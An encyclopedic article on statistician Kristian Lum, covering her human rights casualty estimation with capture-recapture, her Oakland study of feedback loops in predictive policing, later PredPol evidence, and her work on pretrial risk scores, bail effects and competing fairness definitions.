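# Kristian Lum: Career, Main Works and Role in Algorithmic Fairness Research

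## Who is Kristian Lum, and how did she come to human rights statistics?

Kristian Lum is a statistician who works on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to measure this. She is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Kristian Lum* page, she leads a multi-disciplinary team there that studies and measures AI model behaviors that affect society. She is best known for a 2016 study of predictive policing in Oakland, California, and she co-founded the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting in her field. She began her career estimating how many people had died in armed conflicts.

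### Career

Lum went to Rice University to study mathematics and added statistics after an introductory course. She earned a bachelor's degree in both subjects in 2006 and a doctorate in statistical science from Duke University in 2010, according to Amstat News' *Kristian Lum*, a profile in the American Statistical Association's magazine. Harris (2020), in *Kristian Lum*, a later interview for the same magazine, gives the fullest account of her doctoral research and early career. Her dissertation was on Bayesian spatial quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen point of a distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile, varies from place to place. After a short postdoctoral position in Rio de Janeiro and some time off, she joined the Virginia Bioinformatics Institute at Virginia Tech, where she worked on simulations of epidemics, social contagion and disasters. She left for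 DataPad, a start-up founded by Wes McKinney, the creator of the Python data library pandas, and then worked as a data science consultant.

While consulting, she also began working part-time for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to evidence of human rights abuses. Accounts of how long she stayed differ by a year. Harris says she worked there full-time, as lead statistician, from 2015 to early 2020, and WiDS's *Applying Statistics to Promote Fairness and Transparency with Kristian Lum* (2021) also gives five years. The University of Pennsylvania's Warren Center gives six. The longer figure most likely includes her part-time work before 2015.

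Lum started at Penn as a research assistant professor of computer and information science on March 2, 2020. She then joined Twitter as a senior staff researcher on its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, and later moved to the University of Chicago as a research associate professor. Her institutional biographies don't give dates for either move. When the UChicago Data Science Institute announced her appointment, it wrote that she returned to academia after "a change in management" at Twitter, almost certainly Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022. Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the META team's engineering director, on how worried the group was about the new leadership. Lum therefore joined Twitter between March 2020 and October 2022 and moved to Chicago after that. She has since moved to DeepMind, also on an unpublished date, and the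 UChicago Data Science Institute's updated profile lists it as her current post.

### An email to Patrick Ball

About halfway through graduate school, Lum wanted her work to have more effect on the world. According to Duke Magazine's *How Kristian Lum M.S. '08, Ph.D. '10 makes the data matter*, a friend told her about HRDAG, and she wrote to its founder, Patrick Ball, without an introduction, suggesting ways she could help. Ball liked her ideas and invited her on a data collection trip to Colombia, which turned into a summer job.

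Ball had been doing this kind of work since 1991, when he started building databases for human rights groups in El Salvador. His group grew within the American Association for the Advancement of Science until 2003 and then within the technology nonprofit Benetech, before becoming independent in February 2013. Lum's first papers with him therefore carry Benetech's name.

Her task that summer was to estimate the number of people killed in Colombia. She told Harris that the daily work did not feel very different from other statistics projects until the team stopped at a small, somewhat rural cemetery. A woman there recorded the names of the dead and registered the unnamed bodies that people often just left there. Lum said that seeing where the data came from made the data and the project feel much more real. Asked later in the interview what makes a good statistician, she named a willingness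 to "interrogate where the data comes from and what biases could have generated it."

The cemetery register leaves out bodies that nobody brings to the cemetery, and other records have gaps too. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019), in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*, list some of the causes: war destroys institutions, field workers are in danger, and communities have good reason to distrust anyone collecting names. Combining all the lists and removing duplicates gives a count of the documented dead, which can be far below the total.

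### Estimating the deaths that nobody recorded

HRDAG's main tool for the rest is multiple systems estimation, also called capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose a church group has recorded 300 killings and a government office 200, and 60 names appear on both lists. If the office's list is a fair sample of all the dead, the church group's coverage of that list should match its coverage of the whole. It has 60 of the office's 200 names, or 30 percent. Its own 300 names are then about 30 percent of all deaths, and the total is 1,000. The general formula, which HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* derives from the rule for multiplying independent probabilities, is

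N = A × B / M

where A and B are the lengths of the lists and M is the number of shared names. Here that is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. The two lists together document 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 people, which leaves 560 whom neither recorded.

The formula needs four assumptions. The population must not change while the lists are compiled, which is a safe enough assumption for deaths in a past year. Analysts must match records without error, so that they do not count one victim twice because a name was spelled two ways. Every death must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The lists must also be independent, meaning that a death's appearance on one does not change its chance of appearing on the other.

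Human rights data seldom meet the last two conditions. Suppose the true total is still 1,000, but the church group and the office both read the same newspaper. The killings it reports tend to end up on both lists, and the overlap rises from 60 to 100. The formula now gives 300 × 200 / 100 = 600. Since the two lists contain 400 different people, the estimate of the undocumented dead is 200 when the true number is 600, and the error can't be detected from the two lists alone.

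This can happen even when the lists don't share a source. A killing in a city street in daylight is more likely to reach every list than one in a remote village, which alone increases the overlap. Dependence can also reduce the overlap. If the two groups draw on rival political parties, few names appear on both lists, and an overlap of 30 would produce an estimate of 2,000. Lum and Ball (2015) write in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that most of the dependence they meet in practice is positive, so the simple formula usually gives an estimate that is too low.

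Their paper applies the point to killings by police in the United States. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared its own Arrest-Related Deaths database with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The released counts were 1,681 deaths on both lists, 1,939 on only one and 1,704 on only the other. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated a total of 7,427 deaths, including 2,103 on neither list. Lum and Ball thought this assumption implausible. Twenty-six states had relied solely on public media to find deaths for the Arrest-Related Deaths database, and a victim prominent enough to make the news was probably more likely to be on the FBI's list too.

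Two lists cannot measure their own dependence, because they yield three counts and the model has four unknowns. Lum and Ball's solution was to borrow the missing quantity from elsewhere. It is an odds ratio: how many times greater the odds of reaching one list are for a death already on the other. Once an analyst fixes it, the number of unrecorded deaths follows:

unrecorded = odds ratio × (only on first × only on second) / on both

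If the lists are independent (an odds ratio of 1), the released counts give an estimate of 1,966, close to the bureau's more finely divided estimate. Lum and Ball then took odds ratios from HRDAG's data on killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, which included at least three lists for each country. The share of list pairs with positive dependence ranged from 68 percent in Syria to 93 percent in Kosovo. Using these odds ratios in the American calculation gave a total of around 10,000 police killings and raised the unrecorded share from about 28 percent to 47 percent, an increase that an odds ratio of roughly 2.4 is enough to produce.

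The result is a sensitivity analysis, and the size of the estimate depends on the assumption that American record-keeping resembles record-keeping in wars. The two are fairly close in one respect, since the Colombian data include a police list and a list coded from media and nongovernmental reports. Five quite different conflicts also produced similar distributions, which helps the comparison but cannot show that the United States resembles them. The figure also covers only the roughly 70 percent of jurisdictions that reported any data.

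### More lists, and too many models

A third list helps. Each death falls into one of eight cells, depending on which lists include it, and analysts can see seven of them. Those seven counts are just enough to fit a model with a baseline, a term for the reach of each list, and a term for the dependence within each pair. The model then predicts the eighth cell, the deaths on no list. Analysts must assume that there is no further interaction among all three lists at once, because they cannot test for one without the missing eighth count.

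An analyst must also decide which dependencies to include, and the choice affects the estimate. In *Computing Multiple Systems Estimation in R*, Ball (2016) works through an example with four lists of killings in Guatemala's Ixil counties between April 1982 and July 1983, a version of the data he presented at the genocide trial of General Efraín Ríos Montt. The lists document 1,530 deaths. The ten best-scoring models fit almost equally well, yet their estimates of the total range from 2,228 to 2,688. Ball had used the single best model in several earlier projects, including the Ríos Montt trial. He points out that the margin of error around one model is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

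Lum had worked on this problem while still at Duke. In *Measuring Elusive Populations with Bayesian Model Averaging for Multiple Systems Estimation* (2010), Lum, Price and colleagues combined many models to estimate killings and disappearances in Casanare, a rural department of Colombia with almost 300,000 inhabitants. They estimated 5,832 killings between 1998 and 2007, with a 95 percent credible interval of 3,822 to 9,332 (the range that holds the true value with 95 percent probability, given the model and data). They also estimated 2,345 disappearances, with an interval of 1,221 to 4,901.

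Those ranges are very wide, partly by choice. The team had 15 datasets from state agencies and civil society groups. In the companion report *To Count the Uncounted*, Guberek, Guzmán and colleagues (2010) explain that they refused to decide which were best because they regarded that as a political decision. They used all the combinations and accepted the extra uncertainty. The central yearly estimates of killings rise to a peak in 2004 and then fall, but with that uncertainty the intervals overlap so much that the team would not say the differences between years were real.

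Ball called the method used in the Casanare work an "intermediate version." In 2014 Lum, Ball and the statistician James Johndrow implemented a more principled method in dga, a free package for the statistical language R. The package's manual, *Capture-Recapture Estimation using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Johndrow, Lum and Ball, 2015), credits the underlying model to a 1997 paper by David Madigan and Jeremy York.

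The package represents each pattern of dependence as a graph, in which the lists are points and a line joins two lists that depend on each other directly. It uses only "decomposable" graphs, those in which any loop of four or more lists has a shortcut across it, because these have an exact formula for the probability of the observed counts. The user supplies the overlap counts for three, four or five lists and a range of candidate values for the number of unrecorded deaths. As Johndrow and Lum document in *bma.cr*, the main function returns a table with a row for each graph and a column for each candidate value. Each entry is the probability that this graph and this number are both correct. A row's total is therefore the probability of one pattern of dependence, while a column's total is the probability of one death toll, whatever the pattern. The column totals together form the estimate.

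For the Ixil data, dga gives a median of 2,356 killings, with a 95 percent interval of 2,072 to 2,756. The median is close to the best single model's central estimate of 2,331, but dga's interval also reflects the disagreement among models.

Averaging helps only if the set of models includes one close to the truth, and it cannot account for victims who had no chance of appearing on any list. To address the second limit, Lum, Johndrow and Daniel Manrique-Vallier proposed estimating only the number of people whose chance of being recorded exceeds a stated threshold, which narrows the claim and makes the estimate less variable. By 2016, Ball thought another of Manrique-Vallier's methods was probably the best available. It sorts victims into hidden classes within which the lists are independent, and on the Ixil data it gave almost the same answer, 2,360. The package is still in use, and Johndrow,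 Lum and colleagues (2025), in *dga*, list a version from September 2025 with Olivier Binette as maintainer.

### Imprisonment as a contagious disease

At Virginia Tech, Lum learned to work with synthetic populations, simulated sets of residents whose characteristics match census data for a real place, or at least national statistics. Researchers can use these populations to run experiments they could not run on living people. Lum later used one in the Oakland study.

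Lum's first paper on criminal justice was *The contagious nature of imprisonment* (2014), written with Samarth Swarup, Stephen Eubank and James Hawdon. In 2011, the incarceration rate of Black Americans was more than six times that of White Americans, and Black men's imprisonment had grown since 1980 without a matching rise in their rate of offending. Sentences for the same drug offense differed by race, but not by much. The paper examined whether a small difference in sentences could produce a large one in incarceration.

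They borrowed the susceptible–infected–susceptible model from epidemiology, in which people catch a disease, recover and can catch it again. In their model, "infected" means in prison. While a person is inside, each relative and close friend has some risk each month of being imprisoned too. The paper mentions several possible reasons: lost income and stress in the family, contact with other offenders, or closer attention from police and courts to a convict's associates.

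The population began with 1,500 invented people. The program gave them life spans, children, partners and friends according to national statistics, and ran for 200 simulated years. Discarding the first 150 years left 8,856 people joined by 61,376 ties. The monthly risks came from a survey that had asked prisoners which of their relatives were also in prison. For the brother of a jailed man, the risk is 3 percent a month. Over 14 months, the average term White prisoners served for drug possession, that adds up to 1 − 0.97^14, or about 35 percent. Over 17 months, the average for Black prisoners, it adds up to about 40 percent.

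The team then ran the simulation 250 times with White sentence lengths and 250 times with Black ones. Everything else stayed the same, including the network and the monthly risks, and each run started with about 1 percent of people in prison. After 50 years, the average share in prison was about 0.7 percent under White sentences and just under 3 percent under Black ones. In the long run, the shares levelled off at around 1 and 7 percent, respectively.

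The reason is that, in a simplified version of the model, an epidemic sustains itself only if each prisoner "infects" more than one other person on average before release. Lum and her colleagues calculated that this happens once the average sentence exceeds about 16.3 months. The epidemic therefore dies out when sentences average 14 months, but it continues when they average 17, and imprisonment settles at about 3.9 percent.

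To test whether contagion explained the gap between the two groups, Lum and her coauthors also ran a version of the model without it, in which everyone faced the same risk of prison regardless of family and friends. The gap shrank to about 20 percent. The full model's results were also close to California's actual incarceration rates. Starting from the state's rates in the mid-1980s, it reached 2.13 percent for Black residents and 0.33 percent for White residents by 2010, compared with real figures of 2.18 and 0.277 percent. Perhaps more persuasively, it reproduced patterns of return to prison that had not been built into it. People with more past sentences were more likely to return, as in the California data, while in the version without contagion this trend was reversed.

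All this makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it operates. Lum and her coauthors write, "We do not claim that incarceration is contagious." The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Two brothers in prison may have grown up in the same poor household, watched by the same police, without either one's sentence affecting the other's, but the model treats all of that overlap as transmission. Overestimating transmission matters a great deal because of the threshold. If the true rate were a fifth lower, the critical sentence in the simplified version would be about 20 months, and the epidemic would die out in both groups. The simulation also ends a prisoner's influence on the day of release, models Black and White people separately, and takes the difference in sentences as given.

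At Penn, Lum again worked on epidemic models, this time to study a disease, COVID-19. The Warren Center describes two of these projects. In one, she and her collaborators found that jails can speed the spread of the virus in surrounding communities. In the other, they estimated the parameters of an epidemic using only data on deaths and the clinical course of the illness, which they considered among the least unreliable data available.

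## What did her Oakland study show about predictive policing?

Predictive policing uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol and, in some cities, whom to watch. Lum and William Isaac tested the practice in *To predict and serve?* (2016), an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*. They ran a commercial forecasting algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police back to the low-income, largely non-white neighborhoods where they already recorded most drug crime, although Lum and Isaac's estimates suggested that drug use was common throughout the city.

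Isaac was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Michigan State University, according to Isaac and Lum's slides, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). By 2020, The Markup, a nonprofit technology newsroom, identified Isaac as an employee of DeepMind, which Lum joined later.

### Police records and drug use in Oakland

Like Lum's work on war deaths, the study deals with records whose gaps are not random. Officers record more of the crime in places they patrol often, and people who distrust the police report less of it. Lum and Isaac therefore wrote that police records measure "some complex interaction between criminality, policing strategy, and community–police relations." A model trained on these records predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

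Checking this requires a separate estimate of where crime occurs, and for most crimes there isn't one at the local level. Drug use is an exception because health surveys collect data on it. Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population of Oakland with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid of the city. They then compared these estimates with the police department's drug records for 2010.

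Police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than in areas outside these clusters, but estimated drug use mostly followed population density. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reuses the data and gives figures for individual areas. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated daily drug use in the same two areas was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

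### What PredPol's algorithm did with the records

PredPol was one of the largest sellers of predictive policing software in the United States and one of the few to publish its algorithm. The method comes from earthquake research. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, the model assumes that a crime raises the risk of more crime in the same place for a while. For each grid square, the forecast is

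λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted crime rate at time t, and μ is the square's background rate. The sum is over the square's past incidents, which occurred at times tᵢ. The boost from each incident adds up to θ further expected crimes over all future time, and ω sets how fast the boost fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, the boost would halve about every seven days.

The formula does not use race, which PredPol advertised as a safeguard. It also does not account for how incidents get into the records, so it cannot correct for uneven policing.

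Lum and Isaac used the algorithm to make a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately. Yet estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum wrote that the algorithm "would have failed" as a way to predict and prevent crime in Oakland, because police would have learned nothing new from it about where drug use was.

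### How predictions change the data

These results assume that extra patrols do not change the number of crimes police record. Lum and Isaac then reran the algorithm for 2011 without that assumption. Wherever it sent police, they increased the day's observed crimes by 20 percent and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further above the rate elsewhere than in the original run. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions change the data it later learns from.

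An example with invented numbers shows how strong this loop is. Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a day, but police record 6 in the first and 4 in the second. The recorded ratio is 1.5, while the true ratio is 1. The algorithm sends patrols to the first district, where the 20 percent boost raises the recorded daily count to 7.2 and the ratio to 7.2 / 4 = 1.8. If the forecast is an average over the past 180 days, the predicted ratio climbs as boosted days replace older ones. It reaches 1.65 after 90 days and 1.8 after 180, then stays there because the boost always applies to the original 6 incidents.

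Ensign and colleagues proved that a loop can be far worse than this. In their simplest model, an urn holds balls of two colors, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn determines which neighborhood the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The neighborhood that the officer does not visit adds nothing to the data.

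If two neighborhoods have equal crime rates and the urn starts with 6 balls for the first and 4 for the second, the long-run share of visits to the first is random. It averages 60 percent and ends up between about 30 and 86 percent in 95 percent of runs, so the system does not settle on an even split. If the rates are unequal, the officer eventually goes only to the neighborhood with more crime, even when the rates are as close as 10 and 11 percent.

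Crimes reported by residents weaken this loop because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. However, when Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split. They also ran PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland data, using Lum and Isaac's code. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct split.

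Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the data. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two neighborhoods, police would discard 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. The extra patrols then no longer inflate the count, and in simulations PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the true split of crime between the neighborhoods. But the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which the researchers admit is doubtful.

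Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) set a different goal in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*: people who commit a crime should face the same chance of arrest in every district. They prove that their algorithm achieves this despite the feedback if daily crime counts follow a known type of distribution. They also show that without such an assumption, any method that guarantees a fair result must at some point send vast numbers of police to each district in turn.

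### Objections to the study

Some critics said that PredPol uses crime reports, while Lum and Isaac had used arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that the article had simplified its wording for general readers. The Oakland data were in fact crime reports, including incidents that did not lead to an arrest. She added that any police data will be uneven, whether because of patrols or differences in who calls the police.

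The bias may be quite different for other crimes. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. Burglary records depend much more on residents' reports. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the actual crime rate. Reported crime can therefore bias predictions too, though in this case the harm is too little police attention.

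Another objection is that the study places each user's drug crime where that person lives, though people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. This only partly answers the objection, since a party or nightclub may be across town and street dealing does cluster. But producing a 200-fold difference would take a great deal of clustering, and the 20 percent simulation does not depend on the drug-use estimates.

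PredPol also said it did not predict drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug offenses "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." This is close to Lum and Isaac's argument. They had chosen drug crime because the health survey gave them data to compare with police records, and they pointed out that others wanted drug crime forecasts. A federal forecasting contest included drug offenses in one of its categories, and a team led by PredPol's co-founder George Mohler won prizes in the contest. The Markup later found that some departments had used PredPol for drug crime, including in Piscataway, New Jersey, where it made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

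The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study "hypothetical," partly because Oakland did not use PredPol. Lum and Isaac replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that the city had nearly done so. Its 2015–2017 budget set aside $158,400 for the software, but the police department canceled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that PredPol reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighborhoods. Some pages, such as Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California*, report that Oakland's police implemented the algorithm in 2015, which appears to be a mistake. Ferguson's description is still fair, since no officer followed these forecasts and the study shows only what the algorithm would have recommended.

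### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined field data on arrests from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. They disclose in the published version that two of them were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Each day, patrol officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, where they were to spend their spare time on duty. The map came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

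The racial mix of arrests hardly differed between algorithm days and analyst days. In the Southwest division, police arrested 1,818 Black people on algorithm days and 1,887 on the same number of analyst days. Across the three divisions, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. But the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

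The trial therefore gives some evidence that the algorithm's maps did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show that either set of maps was fair. Lum and Isaac had already written that analysts often rely on the same records and reach unequal results too. The trial also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

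The numbers inside the boxes are also small. In Southwest, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of White people stayed at 6. The test across all three divisions found no significant racial difference, but it included only 20 arrests of White people on analyst days and could have missed a fairly large difference. A feedback loop would also have been hard to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so extra crimes recorded on one kind of day would have entered the crime history used to make both maps.

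The trial's evidence on crime reduction is weak as well. When officers spent an average amount of time patrolling the boxes, crime fell by 7.4 percent under the algorithm and 3.5 percent under the analysts, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

### Millions of real predictions

Another 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders came closer to the Oakland result. As The Markup (2021) reports, the team estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, saying the change would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

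Lum and Isaac had to generate their own forecasts because PredPol did not release any. Gizmodo, a technology news site, later found millions of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server, and The Markup analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties, made between 2018 and early 2021. The Markup compared the most-targeted 5 percent of census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, with each jurisdiction as a whole. The most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents in at least 32 of the 38 places and a higher share of low-income households in at least 27. The least-targeted areas had a higher share of White residents in at least 28.

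The overall correlations were modest, with a median across jurisdictions of 0.16 between predictions and the Black share of the population, and −0.26 for the White share. The journalists also could not tell what police did with the predictions. Only two departments supplied any data on this. In one of them, Plainfield, New Jersey, officers had responded to fewer than 2 percent of the predictions, though the records may be incomplete. There was no strong link between predictions and arrests.

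MacDonald attributed the disparity to residents of the targeted areas reporting more crime. The journalist Jesse Singal (2022) made a similar argument in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objecting that The Markup had not tested whether the predictions were accurate. Black Americans are much more likely to be victims of violent crime, so an accurate algorithm would predict more crime where they live. The Markup had stressed that White victims report less violent crime to the police, but Singal showed that this gap is small compared with the difference in victimization. His national figures imply that Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as White people to suffer a completed violent crime. Differences in reporting would raise the ratio in police records only to about 2.6.

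Singal is right that unequal predictions aren't necessarily biased. The Markup's reporters say in their methodology that they couldn't check the predictions' accuracy, and they had no independent measure of crime like the drug survey in Oakland. One of their cases looks like overprediction. PredPol forecast 3,276 assaults in 614 days at a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, where police made 31 arrests in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. But many assaults don't lead to an arrest, and the company said the department had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions.

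Los Angeles, the first city to use PredPol, dropped it in 2020. The police chief cited the cost, and an inspector general had found the program's data too unreliable to tell whether it worked. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021.

### Newer simulations

Researchers still use the Oakland study as a starting point. In *FairSense* (2025), She, Biswas and colleagues simulated predictive policing under 105 combinations of assumptions. On average, their measure of unequal police allocation between districts rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end. The share of crime that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots mattered most and explained 69 percent of the variation. The feedback loop weakened as police learned about more crime in places they had not targeted, which fits the contrast between the 20 percent simulation and the urn model.

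Semsar and colleagues dispute a common reading of the study. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight scenarios and compared PredPol's method with traditional hot spots policing, which maps where past crimes cluster. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police allocation in five. It also had feedback loops, and inequality between neighborhoods grew in all eight scenarios, more often than under the traditional methods. When they used all crime records, most scenarios trended toward more police in White neighborhoods, but when they used only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted police toward Black neighborhoods.

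The Baltimore results are good evidence that the direction of the bias depends on the city and the type of crime, and that older methods can do worse. They do not contradict Lum and Isaac's mechanism, in which the algorithm reproduces whatever pattern is in the records. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. It therefore leaves out the gap between recorded and actual crime that Lum and Isaac set out to measure in Oakland.

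Other researchers now study that gap directly. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses crime records to find comparable areas and check whether their records are consistent, rather than to forecast crime. According to the paper, a mismatch between areas is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

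## What has she done on court risk scores and in the fairness research community?

The gap between recorded and actual crime also matters in court, where judges in many parts of the United States see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The scores come from models trained on arrest records. Lum has studied the harm that bail can do, what it means for a score to be fair, and the flaws of a tool that New York City used.

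### What a pretrial score takes in and puts out

A pretrial risk assessment is a score meant to predict whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or be rearrested. It is usually based on age and criminal history, and sometimes also on interview answers. In New York, the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) interviews nearly everyone police hold until a first court appearance. The agency asks about their ties to the community, looks up their records and gives the judge and both sides' lawyers a recommendation on release, according to *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York.

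Most tools turn a probability into a category such as "low" or "high" risk. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023) explains that choosing the cutoff is a policy decision, drawing on a 2019 primer for judges and lawyers to which Lum and her colleague Tarak Shah contributed. A 20 percent chance of missing court might lead to release in one county and detention in another. Supporters hope the tools will make decisions more consistent and keep fewer people in jail. In a 2018 survey, over 80 percent of public defenders thought the tools worsened racial disparities.

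Nobody has a record of every crime that released defendants commit, so the models learn to predict rearrest instead. Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, show how this can mislead with a hypothetical example in which half of Black defendants and half of White defendants commit a serious crime before trial, but police catch all of the Black offenders and only half of the White ones. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly will flag 50 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of White defendants. An accuracy check will find no bias because the tool's predictions are always right for both groups, even though it rates Black defendants as twice as risky for the same behavior.

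### What bail does to a case

Lum also studied whether setting bail makes a guilty outcome more likely, working with Erwin Ma of New York's Legal Aid Society and Mike Baiocchi of Stanford University. Their full paper appeared in the journal *Observational Studies* in October 2017. The figures here are from a shorter workshop version, *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (Lum and Baiocchi, 2017).

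Lum and Baiocchi used differences between judges to study whether setting bail affects the chance of conviction. Comparing defendants with and without bail would not show this, because judges may set bail more often in serious cases or for people with long records, and these cases might end in conviction anyway. Lum and Baiocchi measured each judge's leniency as the share of defendants the judge released without bail, minus the average for all judges handling the same charge in the same region. They left each defendant's own case out of the calculation.

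They then paired defendants who were as similar as possible but had seen judges who differed as much as possible in leniency, a technique called near-far matching. Both people in a pair were of the same sex and faced the same top charge in the same region. They were also close in age, race, income and recent record. The effect of bail is then

effect = difference in guilty outcomes / difference in bail setting

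where each difference is between the defendants who saw stricter judges and those who saw more lenient ones. The stricter judges set bail in 21 percent of cases and the more lenient ones in 16 percent. Guilty pleas or verdicts followed in 41 and 40 percent of cases, respectively. Before rounding, the ratio is 0.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.49. For every 100 people who had to post bail only because they saw a stricter judge, about 34 more pleaded guilty or were convicted.

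This estimate is based on 56,734 clients of one public defender organization in 2015. Strictly, it applies only to those whose bail depended on which judge they saw, and not directly to defendants for whom every judge would have set bail. HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* reports the result as a 34 percent higher likelihood of a guilty outcome for people who cannot post bail than for those who go free. However, the study measured the effect of setting bail, including on people who paid it, and the increase is in percentage points, not percent.

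The method works only if judges are assigned almost at random. Lum and Baiocchi calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the effect only if it raised the odds of seeing a strict judge by about a third and the odds of conviction by about half. They thought this unlikely. The judge's strictness must also affect the verdict only through bail, a condition that no one can fully test. Because the gap in bail setting is only about 5 points, even a 1-point effect through something other than bail would change the estimate by about 0.2.

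The estimate was higher than those of other recent studies. Lum and Baiocchi suggested that bail does more harm to people who rely on public defenders, and that some of the other studies included cases that ended at the first hearing. The direction of the effect has good support in other research. Megan Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2016) found that pretrial detention in Philadelphia made defendants more likely to plead guilty, be convicted and be sentenced to incarceration.

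### Which kind of fairness?

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the tool had wrongly classed 45 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of White defendants as likely reoffenders. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high scorers in each group were later rearrested.

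Both were right, and when rearrest rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards. Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested. In a group of 100 people with 50 rearrests, it flags 30 of those 50 and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40 percent of the 50 people who are not rearrested. In a group of 100 with 20 rearrests, it flags 12 of those 20 and 8 others, so it wrongly flags 10 percent of the 80 who are not rearrested.

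Lum co-wrote a widely used guide to this debate, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the competing definitions of fairness in one notation. A later version appeared in 2021 as *Algorithmic Fairness: Choices, Assumptions, and Definitions*. The guide's main argument is that much of what makes a system fair or unfair is settled before anyone applies a definition.

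Someone has to choose a tool's goal. A pretrial tool predicts crime and missed court dates, whereas a judge may also consider whether the defendant has children to look after. Police choose whom to arrest, and a tool can treat everyone arrested evenly without correcting for unfair arrests. The available decisions also matter, because if a judge can only release, set bail or detain, no fairness measure will show that a text message reminder or a ride to court might have worked better.

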